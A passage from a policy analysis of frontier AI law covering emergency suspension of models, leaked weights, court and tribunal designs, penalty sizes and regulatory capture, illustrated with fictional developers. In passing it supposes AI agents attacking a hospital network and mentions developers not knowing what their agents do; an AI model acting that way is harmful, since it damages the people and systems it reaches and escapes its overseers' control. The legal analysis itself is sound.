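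The FRONTIER Act addresses the fear of abuse partly through an exclusivity clause, which would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress can probably bind the president in this way. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Jackson explained in an influential opinion that a president's power is weakest when Congress has ruled out the action. A president repelling an attack under way would have a stronger claim to ignore the clause.

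However, the clause depends on the government's reasons, and officials choose which reasons to give. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China or Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Commerce could send the same letter after the FRONTIER Act passed and argue that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic would answer that the real reason was the danger of cyberattacks, and a court would have to decide which reason was a "substantial part" of the decision. The clause also does little about informal requests like the one to OpenAI, because it makes improper actions unenforceable and the government could not have enforced a request anyway. Congress could close the first gap by covering every order that suspends a frontier model for reasons of safety or national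 security.

A broader clause would also have a drawback, because other agencies sometimes need to act. If a developer's AI agents were attacking a hospital network, the FBI might want to seize the servers immediately. Under the current clause, it could argue that the seizure stops a crime rather than prevents a catastrophe, but an FBI agent at the scene should not have to work that out. An exception for stopping an attack in progress would solve this without letting the Pentagon or the White House run a separate system for suspending models.

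Congress could also combine the two American designs. The Secretary could suspend a model at once, but the order would lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. Aviation law has a similar procedure. A pilot or airline that loses its certificate under an emergency order has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must rule within five days. A ten-day limit would let the Secretary act as quickly as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want, and it would have put the June dispute before a judge by 22 June.

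### When the weights are public or stolen

All these powers depend on the developer controlling the model. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own servers and stop supplying the models to its cloud partners. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, which takes about 67 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has enough memory to run it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as goods that inspectors can track by serial number. A suspension order has the same limitation once copies of the weights have spread.

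Section 8 would apply to a fine-tuned copy of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer's group and people who knowingly act in concert with it. Anyone else who has already downloaded the weights, such as a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service, could keep using them. A website that hosts the files might count as acting in concert while it works with the developer, but probably not if it posted them independently. The Secretary could issue a separate order against a company that has adapted the model, but only if that company is itself a frontier developer.

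The EU has the same problem. If the Commission ordered Sabine, the fictional company that publishes its weights, to recall a model, Sabine could delete its download page and warn its users. But Tolley, which had adapted the model for law firms, would still have its copy. Article 93 would not normally apply to Tolley, because its modification was too small to make it a developer.

An order issued after publication still stops the developer from improving the model or publishing a stronger version, and it cuts off users who rely on the developer's servers because they lack suitable hardware. If a flaw makes the published model dangerous only when used with a tool that the developer runs, suspending that tool may be enough.

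If a model is stolen, suspending it fully could do more harm than good, because honest users would lose it while the thief kept it. Security teams might need the model to find the weaknesses that the thief was about to exploit. The partial reopening of Mythos 5 on 26 June allowed for this by giving access to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Section 8 would let the Secretary order a similar partial restriction from the start.

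The power is therefore most useful before the weights leave the developer's control. Because section 8 covers deployment as well as development and internal use, the Secretary could forbid a company from publishing a model's weights while still allowing customers to use the model on the company's servers. But the Secretary would have to base such an order on a forecast of what the model might do after someone removed its safeguards, which is harder to prove than a flaw in a model already on sale.

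## Courts and tribunals for enforcing the code

None of the laws and bills on frontier AI creates a special court. In the United States, the government has to sue a developer and win before the developer pays anything. In the EU, the Commission itself decides whether a developer broke the law and can fine it, and the developer has to go to court to overturn the decision. Other technical fields, such as competition, nuclear safety and pollution, have specialist tribunals that a legislature could copy, though the US Constitution makes some of these designs hard to use in the United States.

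### A penalty suit in the United States

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the federal Attorney General can sue a developer for a civil penalty and an injunction (a court order to comply). A state attorney general can do the same after opting in to receive the reports that developers and verifiers send to the Under Secretary. Before suing, the state must normally send notice and a copy of the complaint to the federal Attorney General, who may join the case.

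If the Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case pauses. It resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue, settle for a small sum in a binding judgment, and probably end the state's case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

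An IVO may refer violations of the verification rules to the attorneys general, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to sue, so the official who knows the field best would have to persuade the Justice Department to act. The Congressional Research Service briefing *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the department may turn down such cases because of its resources, its view of the evidence or other priorities. Congress can avoid this by letting an agency bring its own suits. California, New York and Illinois also rely mainly on lawsuits by their attorneys general.

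A suit starts with a complaint that sets out the alleged breach. The developer usually asks the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the facts alleged would not break the law even if they were true. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath, often for a year or more. Each side hires experts, and the judge can exclude those whose methods are unreliable. If important facts are still in dispute, the case goes to trial. In a federal penalty case, either side can demand a jury to decide whether the developer broke the law, but the judge sets the penalty, as the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987). The loser can appeal. Appeal judges decide legal questions afresh but seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

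The median federal civil case that goes to trial takes roughly three years to get there. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would release about 39 in that time. The government can seek faster protection by asking for a preliminary injunction within days of suing, but it has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause serious harm. It could rarely meet that test in a case about a vague framework or a late report.

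### A Commission decision and the EU courts

A case under the AI Act can start with a complaint from a company that builds on a developer's model, an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, or the Commission's own monitoring. The Commission collects documents and may test the model. If it thinks the developer broke the act intentionally or negligently, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and lets the developer answer them. It then adopts a decision that sets out the breach and the fine.

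The developer has two months and ten days to challenge the decision in the General Court in Luxembourg, where three or five judges normally hear the case without a jury. They can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its power. On complex technical questions they look only for a manifest error. Even so, in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check that the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it could support the conclusion.

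Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over the fine itself, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase it. A court could agree that a developer's tests were inadequate but halve the fine because the law was new and unclear. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

EU judges will also have to decide how much legal protection a developer gets from following the code of practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind the courts, although they are the most authoritative reading of the act until a court rules. But the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines without a reason compatible with equal treatment. A developer that relied on the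 guidelines would therefore have a good defence against a Commission fine, but a weaker one if a customer sued it in a national court.

Cases against large companies in other fields show how long each route can take.

| Case | Start | First decision | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Dish Network, over unwanted sales calls | Suit, March 2009 | Trial court, June 2017 | Settlement after appeal, December 2020 |
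| California v. Johnson & Johnson, over marketing of surgical mesh | Suit, May 2016 | Trial court, January 2020 | US Supreme Court declined to hear it, February 2023 |
| Google Shopping, EU competition law | Formal investigation, November 2010 | Commission fine, June 2017 | Court of Justice, September 2024 |

These were big, hard-fought cases, and a dispute over a missed reporting deadline should take much less time. The EU can also move faster. The Commission fined the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after opening formal proceedings. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged the Commission's decision to bring it under the Digital Markets Act, and the General Court ruled in eight months because it had agreed to expedite the case.

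In the United States, a developer keeps its money until the government has won, so it gains by prolonging the case. In the EU, a company that challenges a fine must pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so delay hurts the company even if its challenge eventually succeeds. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that the fine was invalid until October 2024.

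### Juries and civil penalties

The Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in certain federal civil cases, limits Congress's power to let the Under Secretary or a tribunal of experts impose fines directly, as the Commission does. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose penalties for securities fraud. The main reason was that civil penalties punish, and the courts that historically imposed such punishment used juries. The Court also noted that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

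The Court recognizes an exception for "public rights" but has never fully defined it. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), it used this exception to let a federal commission uphold workplace safety fines without a jury, because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. Some duties in a safety code, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours, also resemble no common-law claim. But a knowingly false statement in a release report looks much more like fraud, and a failure to keep safeguards adequate looks somewhat like negligence. A tribunal that could fine developers for late reports but not for lying would be of limited use. Congress would be taking a risk even with the publishing and reporting duties, because the Court warned in *Jarkesy* that judges must apply the exception with care.

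The Supreme Court upheld a safer procedure, by 8 votes to 1, in *FCC v. AT&T* on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay about $196 million in penalties for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure because the orders did not bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins at a new trial, where a jury can decide the facts without regard to the FCC's findings. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also stresses that companies have a statutory right to a jury before anyone can enforce the penalty.

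Congress could copy this for frontier AI. The Under Secretary, perhaps advised by technical experts, would investigate, hear the developer's case and publish a penalty order with reasons. The developer could pay or wait for a jury trial. The order would have to remain non-binding in practice, so Congress should attach no interest or extra penalty to a refusal to pay, and the Under Secretary could not hold the unpaid order against the developer in another matter. That last condition would be difficult for a regulator that deals with the same five or ten companies every week.

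The drawback is that a rich developer may refuse to pay. The phone companies paid first and sued afterwards, partly because they did not want to defy their main regulator. Trials are expensive and defying a regulator can hurt a company's reputation, but the Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. Even so, other developers would learn from a published order with reasons what the regulator considers a breach, years before a jury reached a verdict.

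The AT&T decision also gives some support to a second design, in which the developer chooses between an agency tribunal and a federal court. A developer that picks the tribunal gives up a jury trial, perhaps to get a quicker ruling or because it would rather explain its weapons tests to three scientists than to twelve jurors.

On the same day, the Court ruled in a separate case that an order to give up illegal profits is an equitable remedy, which judges grant without a jury. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that the defendant, Sripetch, contested a $4.1 million demand, arguing that no victim had a measurable loss. The Court held that the remedy is measured by the defendant's gain. This could suit frontier AI, where a serious breach may not have hurt anyone yet. If a developer skipped a required test and released a model six weeks early,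 a judge could order it to hand over what it earned in those weeks. The FRONTIER Act provides only for penalties and injunctions, so Congress would have to authorise the remedy clearly.

These limits apply to the federal government. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so whether a developer sued under California's SB 53 could demand a jury depends on the state's constitution. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that defendants had no right to a jury in penalty cases under two consumer protection laws. A judge alone decided the Johnson & Johnson case, which was brought under those laws. No court has settled the question for SB 53.

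### Who interprets the law and who can remove the judges

A tribunal inside the executive branch could still do useful work that involves no penalties, such as deciding whether a framework meets the minimum requirements. Three more Supreme Court decisions affect how much authority it would have.

Since *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. An expert tribunal might spend years developing a consistent view of what "loss of control" means, and a federal judge could reject that view in the first appeal. The tribunal's factual findings would be more likely to survive. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* also allows Congress to expressly give the regulator power to define a term,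 and courts then mainly check whether the definition stays within that power. Defining "loss of control" by regulation would therefore give developers more certainty than leaving it to a tribunal.

*Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets a company challenge the constitutionality of an agency's structure in federal court without waiting for the agency's hearing to end. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an in-house case in January 2020 against Axon, which makes police body cameras, over its purchase of a competitor. Axon sued at once, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in April 2023 that the suit could proceed. The FTC dropped its case that October without deciding whether the purchase was lawful. The first frontier developer to appear before a new AI tribunal would almost certainly use the same tactic.

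The most important decision for tribunal independence is *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), in which the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that Congress cannot stop the president from removing FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority counted in-house adjudication among the executive powers the president must be able to control. The members of an AI commission that ruled on developers' cases would therefore probably serve at the president's pleasure. Both Anthropic's supporters and its critics have reason to dislike this, since a president who wanted to punish or protect a company could replace the people judging it.

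In a separate decision the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI tribunal would have no such history. The Court left open whether the president can remove the judges of bodies like the Tax Court, which are called courts but lie outside the regular judiciary. The dissenting justices saw no principle that would protect those judges. The position of administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies, is also unclear.

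Congress can still limit a president's influence over a tribunal by requiring Senate approval of each member, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from members of both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. Regular federal judges would be more reliably independent because they hold office for life, but few of them know anything about testing an AI model for weapons risks.

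### Four specialist models

At the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a judge or senior lawyer chairs a panel with two other members who add expertise, often as economists, accountants or people from business. In appeals against fines for anti-competitive conduct, the panel can examine the merits and replace the regulator's decision with its own. The tribunal is quick by the standards of competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, on 30 November 2021, and the tribunal ruled on Meta's challenge on 14 June 2022. It rejected most of the challenge but found that the CMA had wrongly withheld information from the company. The tribunal often protects trade secrets through a confidentiality ring, which allows only named lawyers and experts to see the documents. An AI tribunal would need all of these features, but with computer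 scientists, security specialists and biologists in place of the economists.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards decide disputes over nuclear licences. Congress authorised them in 1962. Each has three members, one qualified to conduct hearings and two with technical or similar qualifications, such as nuclear engineers or environmental scientists. Members of the public who would be affected can join a case if they raise a specific objection. The boards' speed has varied widely. Louisiana Energy Services applied to build a uranium enrichment plant in 1991 and gave up in 1998, after long hearings and an adverse ruling. It applied for a different site in December 2003 and had its licence by June 2006, helped by a timetable the commission had set in advance. AI regulation could borrow the boards' use of technical judges and learn from their experience with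 sensitive evidence. Their weakness is limited independence, since the commission employs the judges and can overrule them.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was designed for secrecy. The Chief Justice assigns 11 ordinary federal judges to serve on it for up to seven years alongside their regular work. They review applications to spy on suspected foreign agents in the United States, usually after hearing only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 they approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. These figures overstate how readily the judges approve applications, because the government often changes a weak one before they rule. In one three-month period of 2013, the judges' questions led to substantial changes in about a quarter of the matters before them.

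Hearing only the government's side has led to serious mistakes at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. No opposing lawyer had been there to catch them. Since 2015 the court has been able to ask a panel of outside lawyers and experts for advice on new questions. An AI court could usefully copy its secure facilities, its judges' access to classified material and its practice of borrowing judges from other courts. But the developer should be present whenever possible, because it knows its model best.

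India's National Green Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2010, has the widest remedies. Judges and expert members sit together and can award compensation, order a polluter to restore the environment and take up a case on their own initiative. On 7 May 2020, gas leaked from an LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed at least 11 people. The next day, the tribunal ordered the company to deposit 500 million rupees, about $6.6 million, towards the damage. A comparable AI tribunal could order a developer to pay for repairs to computer systems that its AI agents had attacked, without each victim having to sue.

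The Indian tribunal has often had far fewer than the ten judicial and ten expert members that its statute requires, because governments have been slow to fill vacancies. In 2022 the Supreme Court of India ruled that the tribunal could not leave its decisions to outside expert committees, a habit that defeats the purpose of having experts on the bench. A tribunal that starts its own cases, investigates them through its own committees and then decides them also gives the accused company reason to doubt its neutrality.

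| | UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | US licensing boards | US surveillance court | India's green tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Judge or lawyer with two lay experts | Hearing specialist with two technical judges | General judges, optional advisers | Judges with scientists and officials |
| Speed | Months for urgent reviews, longer for large appeals | Often two years or more | Often days | Six-month target, often missed |
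| Secrecy | Confidentiality rings | Closed sessions when needed | Almost complete | Mostly open |
| Independence | Separate from regulators, fixed terms | Judges work for the regulator | Life-tenured judges | Government fills the posts |
| Remedies | Confirm, cancel or change a decision | Grant, refuse or set conditions on a licence | Approve, narrow or refuse an application | Compensation, restoration, orders to stop |
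| Caseload | Appeals and many private claims | Small, depends on licence applications | Hundreds of applications a year | Thousands of cases a year |

### One dispute before two tribunals

Suppose a regulator requires every safety framework to set a measurable limit for each listed danger and name a test that can detect a breach. Brandt, the fictional large developer, promises that none of its models will raise a novice's chance of drafting a workable plan for a nerve agent by more than 10 percentage points. It tests each model on 60 volunteers, half of whom are allowed to use the model. In the latest test, 9 of the 30 with the model succeed and 7 of the 30 without it, a difference of 6.7 points.

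Brandt reports that the model is within the limit. The regulator considers the framework inadequate because the test is too small. The usual margin of error for such a comparison is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 30 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.22, or 22 points

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 29. The regulator orders Brandt to use a test with a margin of 5 points, which takes about 600 volunteers in each group. Brandt answers that recruiting and supervising 1,200 people would take four months, and that it releases a model every four weeks.

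Brandt has two months to appeal to a tribunal like the British one. A judge, a statistician and a toxicologist hear the case. The details of the test could help a real attacker, so the judge sets up a confidentiality ring. The two sides' statisticians give evidence together and answer the panel's questions. They accept the same formula and disagree only about how small the margin needs to be. The panel finds that 30 volunteers per group are far too few, but that the regulator has not justified demanding 600 every time. About 150 per group would give a margin of 10 points, enough to clear a model if the test shows it gives no help at all. The panel changes the order so that Brandt starts with 150 and runs the larger test only if the result is inconclusive. It publishes its reasons nine months after the appeal, with the test details removed, and other developers adjust their own tests.

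Before a board like the nuclear ones, Brandt would be an applicant seeking approval of its framework and would have to prove that its test was good enough. The same evidence is worse for Brandt here, because any uncertainty counts against the applicant. The board, made up of a hearing specialist, a statistician and a toxicologist, can refuse approval without working out what number would suffice. A group of local residents joins the case and objects that the volunteers had no access to laboratory planning software, a point that neither Brandt nor the regulator had raised. The board asks for a new test that includes the software. The hearing takes two years, and Brandt's first appeal goes to the regulator that wrote the rule.

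Whether Brandt can release models during those two years matters more than the final ruling. If it needs approval first, as a nuclear plant does, it loses about 26 releases. If its old framework stays in force, the public relies for two years on a test that can hardly detect anything. Licensing boards make most sense where the law already requires companies to get permission before acting, and none of the frontier AI laws requires that. The British design better suits a code that lets developers release first and answer for it later. But the residents' objection was a good one, so a tribunal on the British model should accept written submissions from outsiders.

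An ordinary American court could reach a similar result on an injunction with good experts. A penalty case would be harder because jurors without security clearances would have to judge what a nerve-agent test can show. When the government seeks a fine and an injunction in the same suit, *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959) normally requires the jury to decide any shared facts before the judge rules on the injunction.

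### Proposals for an AI court

Few people have published proposals for an AI court, and fewer have designed one to enforce a safety code. The closest proposal is *Law at the speed of innovation*, by Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. She argues that general courts are too backlogged to look closely at every new technology, and that adjudicators who understand how AI systems fail would ask better questions. Her main model is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose fines the Supreme Court upheld in *Atlas Roofing*. The commission hears employers who contest workplace safety citations, and its judges cannot regulate or bring cases.

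*Jarkesy* and *Slaughter* weakened the constitutional case for that model. Dominguez Braswell herself doubts that it is broad enough for AI and suggests two alternatives. One is a tribunal that hears private disputes when both sides agree to use it. The other is an advisory tribunal that gives ordinary courts nonbinding answers to technical questions. The advisory tribunal avoids most of the constitutional problems because a regular judge still decides the case, and Congress could add it to the FRONTIER Act in a paragraph. In Brandt's case, a judge could ask the tribunal how many volunteers a 10-point limit requires.

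*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an AI Court that would resemble a constitutional court more than a tribunal that imposes fines. It would choose its own cases, set precedents on the values that AI systems should follow, and publish decisions that the public could understand and debate. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests specialised courts, possibly including a new European body, or an international agency with its own monitors and adjudicators. National courts could ask the agency for guidance on new principles, much as they now refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends that anyone planning to enforce a treaty on advanced AI study the International Criminal Court, though it concedes that the court's model does not transfer neatly.

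*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes courts inside AI companies. Five to seven full-time staff would interpret the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, and developers would use the rulings to train the models. Such a court could not enforce a statute, since the company would employ its members. But the proposal is relevant to public tribunals with few cases, because courts that set precedents can influence a whole industry with a small number of judgments. Darmon and Reed blame the failure of Meta's Oversight Board, which decides appeals over posts on the company's platforms, partly on the narrow effect of its rulings. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and each decision applied only to nearly identical posts.

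### A court for a handful of defendants

If 12 developers fall under a code and each contests one official decision every two years, there would be six cases a year. An American federal trial judge receives several hundred new civil and criminal cases a year, so even if each AI case took ten times as much work as an average one, six of them would not fill one judge's time. A full bench of expert judges who heard only these cases would be expensive, and good candidates would be reluctant to join it.

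Adding other AI disputes would give a specialist court more cases, but few of them would need the skills used to assess, for example, a nerve-agent test. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu (2026) analysed federal court opinions in which AI plays a part in the parties' arguments and found seven recurring areas of dispute. Judges mostly resolved these disputes with existing legal doctrines, and the outcome depended more on which harms the existing statutes recognise than on where AI had caused harm. A judge who knows those statutes is usually the right person to hear such a case.

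A specialized court also sees the same few companies repeatedly. In 1910 Congress created a Commerce Court to review federal orders on railway rates. The court often sided with the railways, many people came to think the railways had captured it, and Congress abolished it in 1913. Frontier developers would be an even smaller group, with better lawyers than the government can afford. Regular judges, who spend most of their time on other cases, are less likely to absorb one industry's views.

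Borrowing judges from other courts, as the surveillance court does, solves much of this. In 1978, Congress created a separate court to review the surveillance court's decisions, and it did not hear a case until 2002. Keeping that court available cost very little because its three judges had other work. For frontier AI, the Chief Justice could assign five or six federal judges to hear cases under the code, and give them training, secure facilities and technical advisers. They would keep their life tenure, which solves the problem that *Slaughter* creates for a commission. Critics would object that one person chooses the judges, as they have long done with the surveillance court, but Congress could require the judges to be drawn by lot from volunteers instead.

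Ordinary courts already have some tools for handling technical questions. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert or refer a question to a special master, a temporary official who reports back. In the early 1950s Judge Charles Wyzanski went further and hired an economist, Carl Kaysen, as his law clerk for an antitrust case against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation. Judges seldom use these powers, partly because the parties prefer their own experts. A code could require a neutral expert in any case that depends on tests of a model.

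Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 imposes special duties on a few of the largest technology firms. The Competition and Markets Authority designated the first two, Google and Apple, in October 2025. Parliament chose the Competition Appeal Tribunal to hear the firms' challenges, and the tribunal already had enough other work to justify its staff. A British frontier AI law could use the same tribunal and add AI specialists to its members. The EU treaties allow specialised courts attached to the General Court, but the only one so far, for disputes between the EU and its staff, lasted from 2005 to 2016. A chamber of the General Court that regularly hears AI cases would be easier to set up and disband than a new specialised court.

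Borrowed judges would help most with injunctions and with challenges to the regulator's decisions, where no jury sits. They could not make a federal penalty trial much faster or more expert, because a jury would still decide the facts. If Congress wants specialists to decide most disputes about whether a framework or test is good enough, it should let developers and the regulator bring those disputes to the borrowed judges before anyone seeks a fine.

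## Penalties and enforcement when the regulated firms are few

Maximum fines for breaking frontier AI laws range from about $20,000 in South Korea to billions of dollars in the EU. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a company under these laws. Because the laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, each regulator will deal with the same few firms repeatedly, which affects how much a fine can achieve and how willing officials are to seek one.

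### The maximum penalties on one scale

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The American laws use fixed sums, and the FRONTIER Act multiplies its sum by the number of days a breach lasts. South Korea's act allows a fine of up to 30 million won.

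The table applies each maximum to a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that level.

| Law | Maximum | One breach lasting a year | Share of $65 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 0.00003% | 10 seconds |
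| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for a repeat | 0.005% | 24 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million | 0.6% | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.95 billion | 3% | 11 days |
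| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | $3.65 billion | 5.6% | 20 days |

Companies calculate a revenue rate by scaling up a recent month's or quarter's revenue to a full year, so a fast-growing company's rate is well above its audited turnover. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $5.4 billion in December. Its revenue rate in December is about $65 billion, but its turnover for the year is $38.4 billion, and a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.15 billion. The AI Act bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine decided during a boom is based on an older, smaller figure.

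The EU's maximum fine is the same whether a developer breaks a safety duty, withholds documents or ignores an order to withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is ten times higher for breaking an emergency order than for other breaches. Wilfully breaching an order is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. A manager may fear prosecution more than any fine on the company. The EU sets a higher maximum, €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, for prohibited uses of AI. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine for a developer that loses control of a frontier model is less than half that for a company that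 sells such a system.

The fine for a year's breach of the FRONTIER Act exceeds the EU maximum for any developer with turnover below about $12 billion. Quill, the fictional laboratory with no revenue, could be fined at most €15 million in the EU, but $365 million under the bill, an eighth of all it has spent on AI development. In California it would pay nothing, because SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Quill would still have to report an incident to the state, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

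The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. In the Johnson & Johnson case over surgical mesh, a California judge imposed $1,250 for each of about 275,000 misleading communications, a total of $344 million, which an appeal court cut to $302 million. If a court treated a false safety statement sent to 1,000 business customers as 1,000 violations, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 billion. However, the act's wording gives little support for counting that way, and the developer would argue that it had made one statement.

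The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a very low fine for a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering, at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The registration requirement is in the same section as the duties that carry a $1 million daily fine, so the Attorney General could ask for the higher amount, but a court would probably apply the penalty that Congress wrote specifically for registration.

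### When a fine is large enough

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the developer with $65 billion in revenue skips a required test and releases a model six weeks early, raising its revenue for those weeks by a tenth, or about $750 million. If it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine is above that amount, but the FRONTIER Act's maximum for 42 days is $42 million, and California's is $1 million.

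The calculation leaves out much of what a company fears, including injunctions, lawsuits from customers and the loss of government contracts. It also treats revenue as profit. But the state fines are too small to deter companies even after correcting for both problems. At the signing of SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", though he called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips. A published finding that a developer broke state law is likely to hurt the developer more than the fine.

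According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the fine at 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computation, the maximum would be $100 million, then $300 million. Such a fine rises with the cost of training and works for a company like Quill that has no sales, but training costs are secret and accountants can allocate them in several ways. Congress could set the maximum at a percentage of turnover or of training cost, whichever is higher, and keep the daily fine for breaches that continue after a warning.

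### What changes when there are few firms

A restaurant regulator can learn what normal practice is by inspecting thousands of restaurants, but a frontier AI regulator has only a handful of developers to compare. Each developer also knows far more about its own models than any official does. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

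The European Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has little choice but to work with developers, because they have to connect their models. An implementing regulation lets the Commission specify the technical means and conditions of access, which limits developers' control over what the testers see.

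The regulator also needs staff who have worked on frontier models, most of whom are at the companies it regulates. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute from 2024, had been a researcher at OpenAI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of favouritism, but an official who hopes to work in the industry may be more reluctant to antagonise a company when it is one of a few possible employers than when it is one of hundreds.

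With so few defendants, almost every case sets a precedent. If the Commission loses its first case because a court finds that the AI Act does not cover testing, all the developers learn this at once. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains how a party that expects to be in court repeatedly can settle the cases it would lose and fight the ones that would produce a useful rule. Both the regulator and the developers are in that position. A cautious regulator may therefore start with missing paperwork, where it is sure to win, and leave dangerous conduct until later.

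Penalties can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The June suspension cut off every user of two Anthropic models, and a company that has built its software on one model may need weeks to switch. Prosecutors have faced this problem with banks. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle money-laundering charges and avoided prosecution. A few months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute. A fine harms customers less than a halt, so the regulator may prefer fines even when a halt is the right remedy.

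### Company drafts, lobbying and elections

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic reason to expect it. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise easily, while members of the public, who each have little at stake, cannot. Frontier AI fits this description unusually well because its developers are few and each has a lot at stake.

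Companies have tried to shape these codes at every stage. While independent experts were drafting the EU's code of practice, developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave developers privileged access. The experts had to ask developers how they test their models in order to write workable rules, but they could have published the answers.

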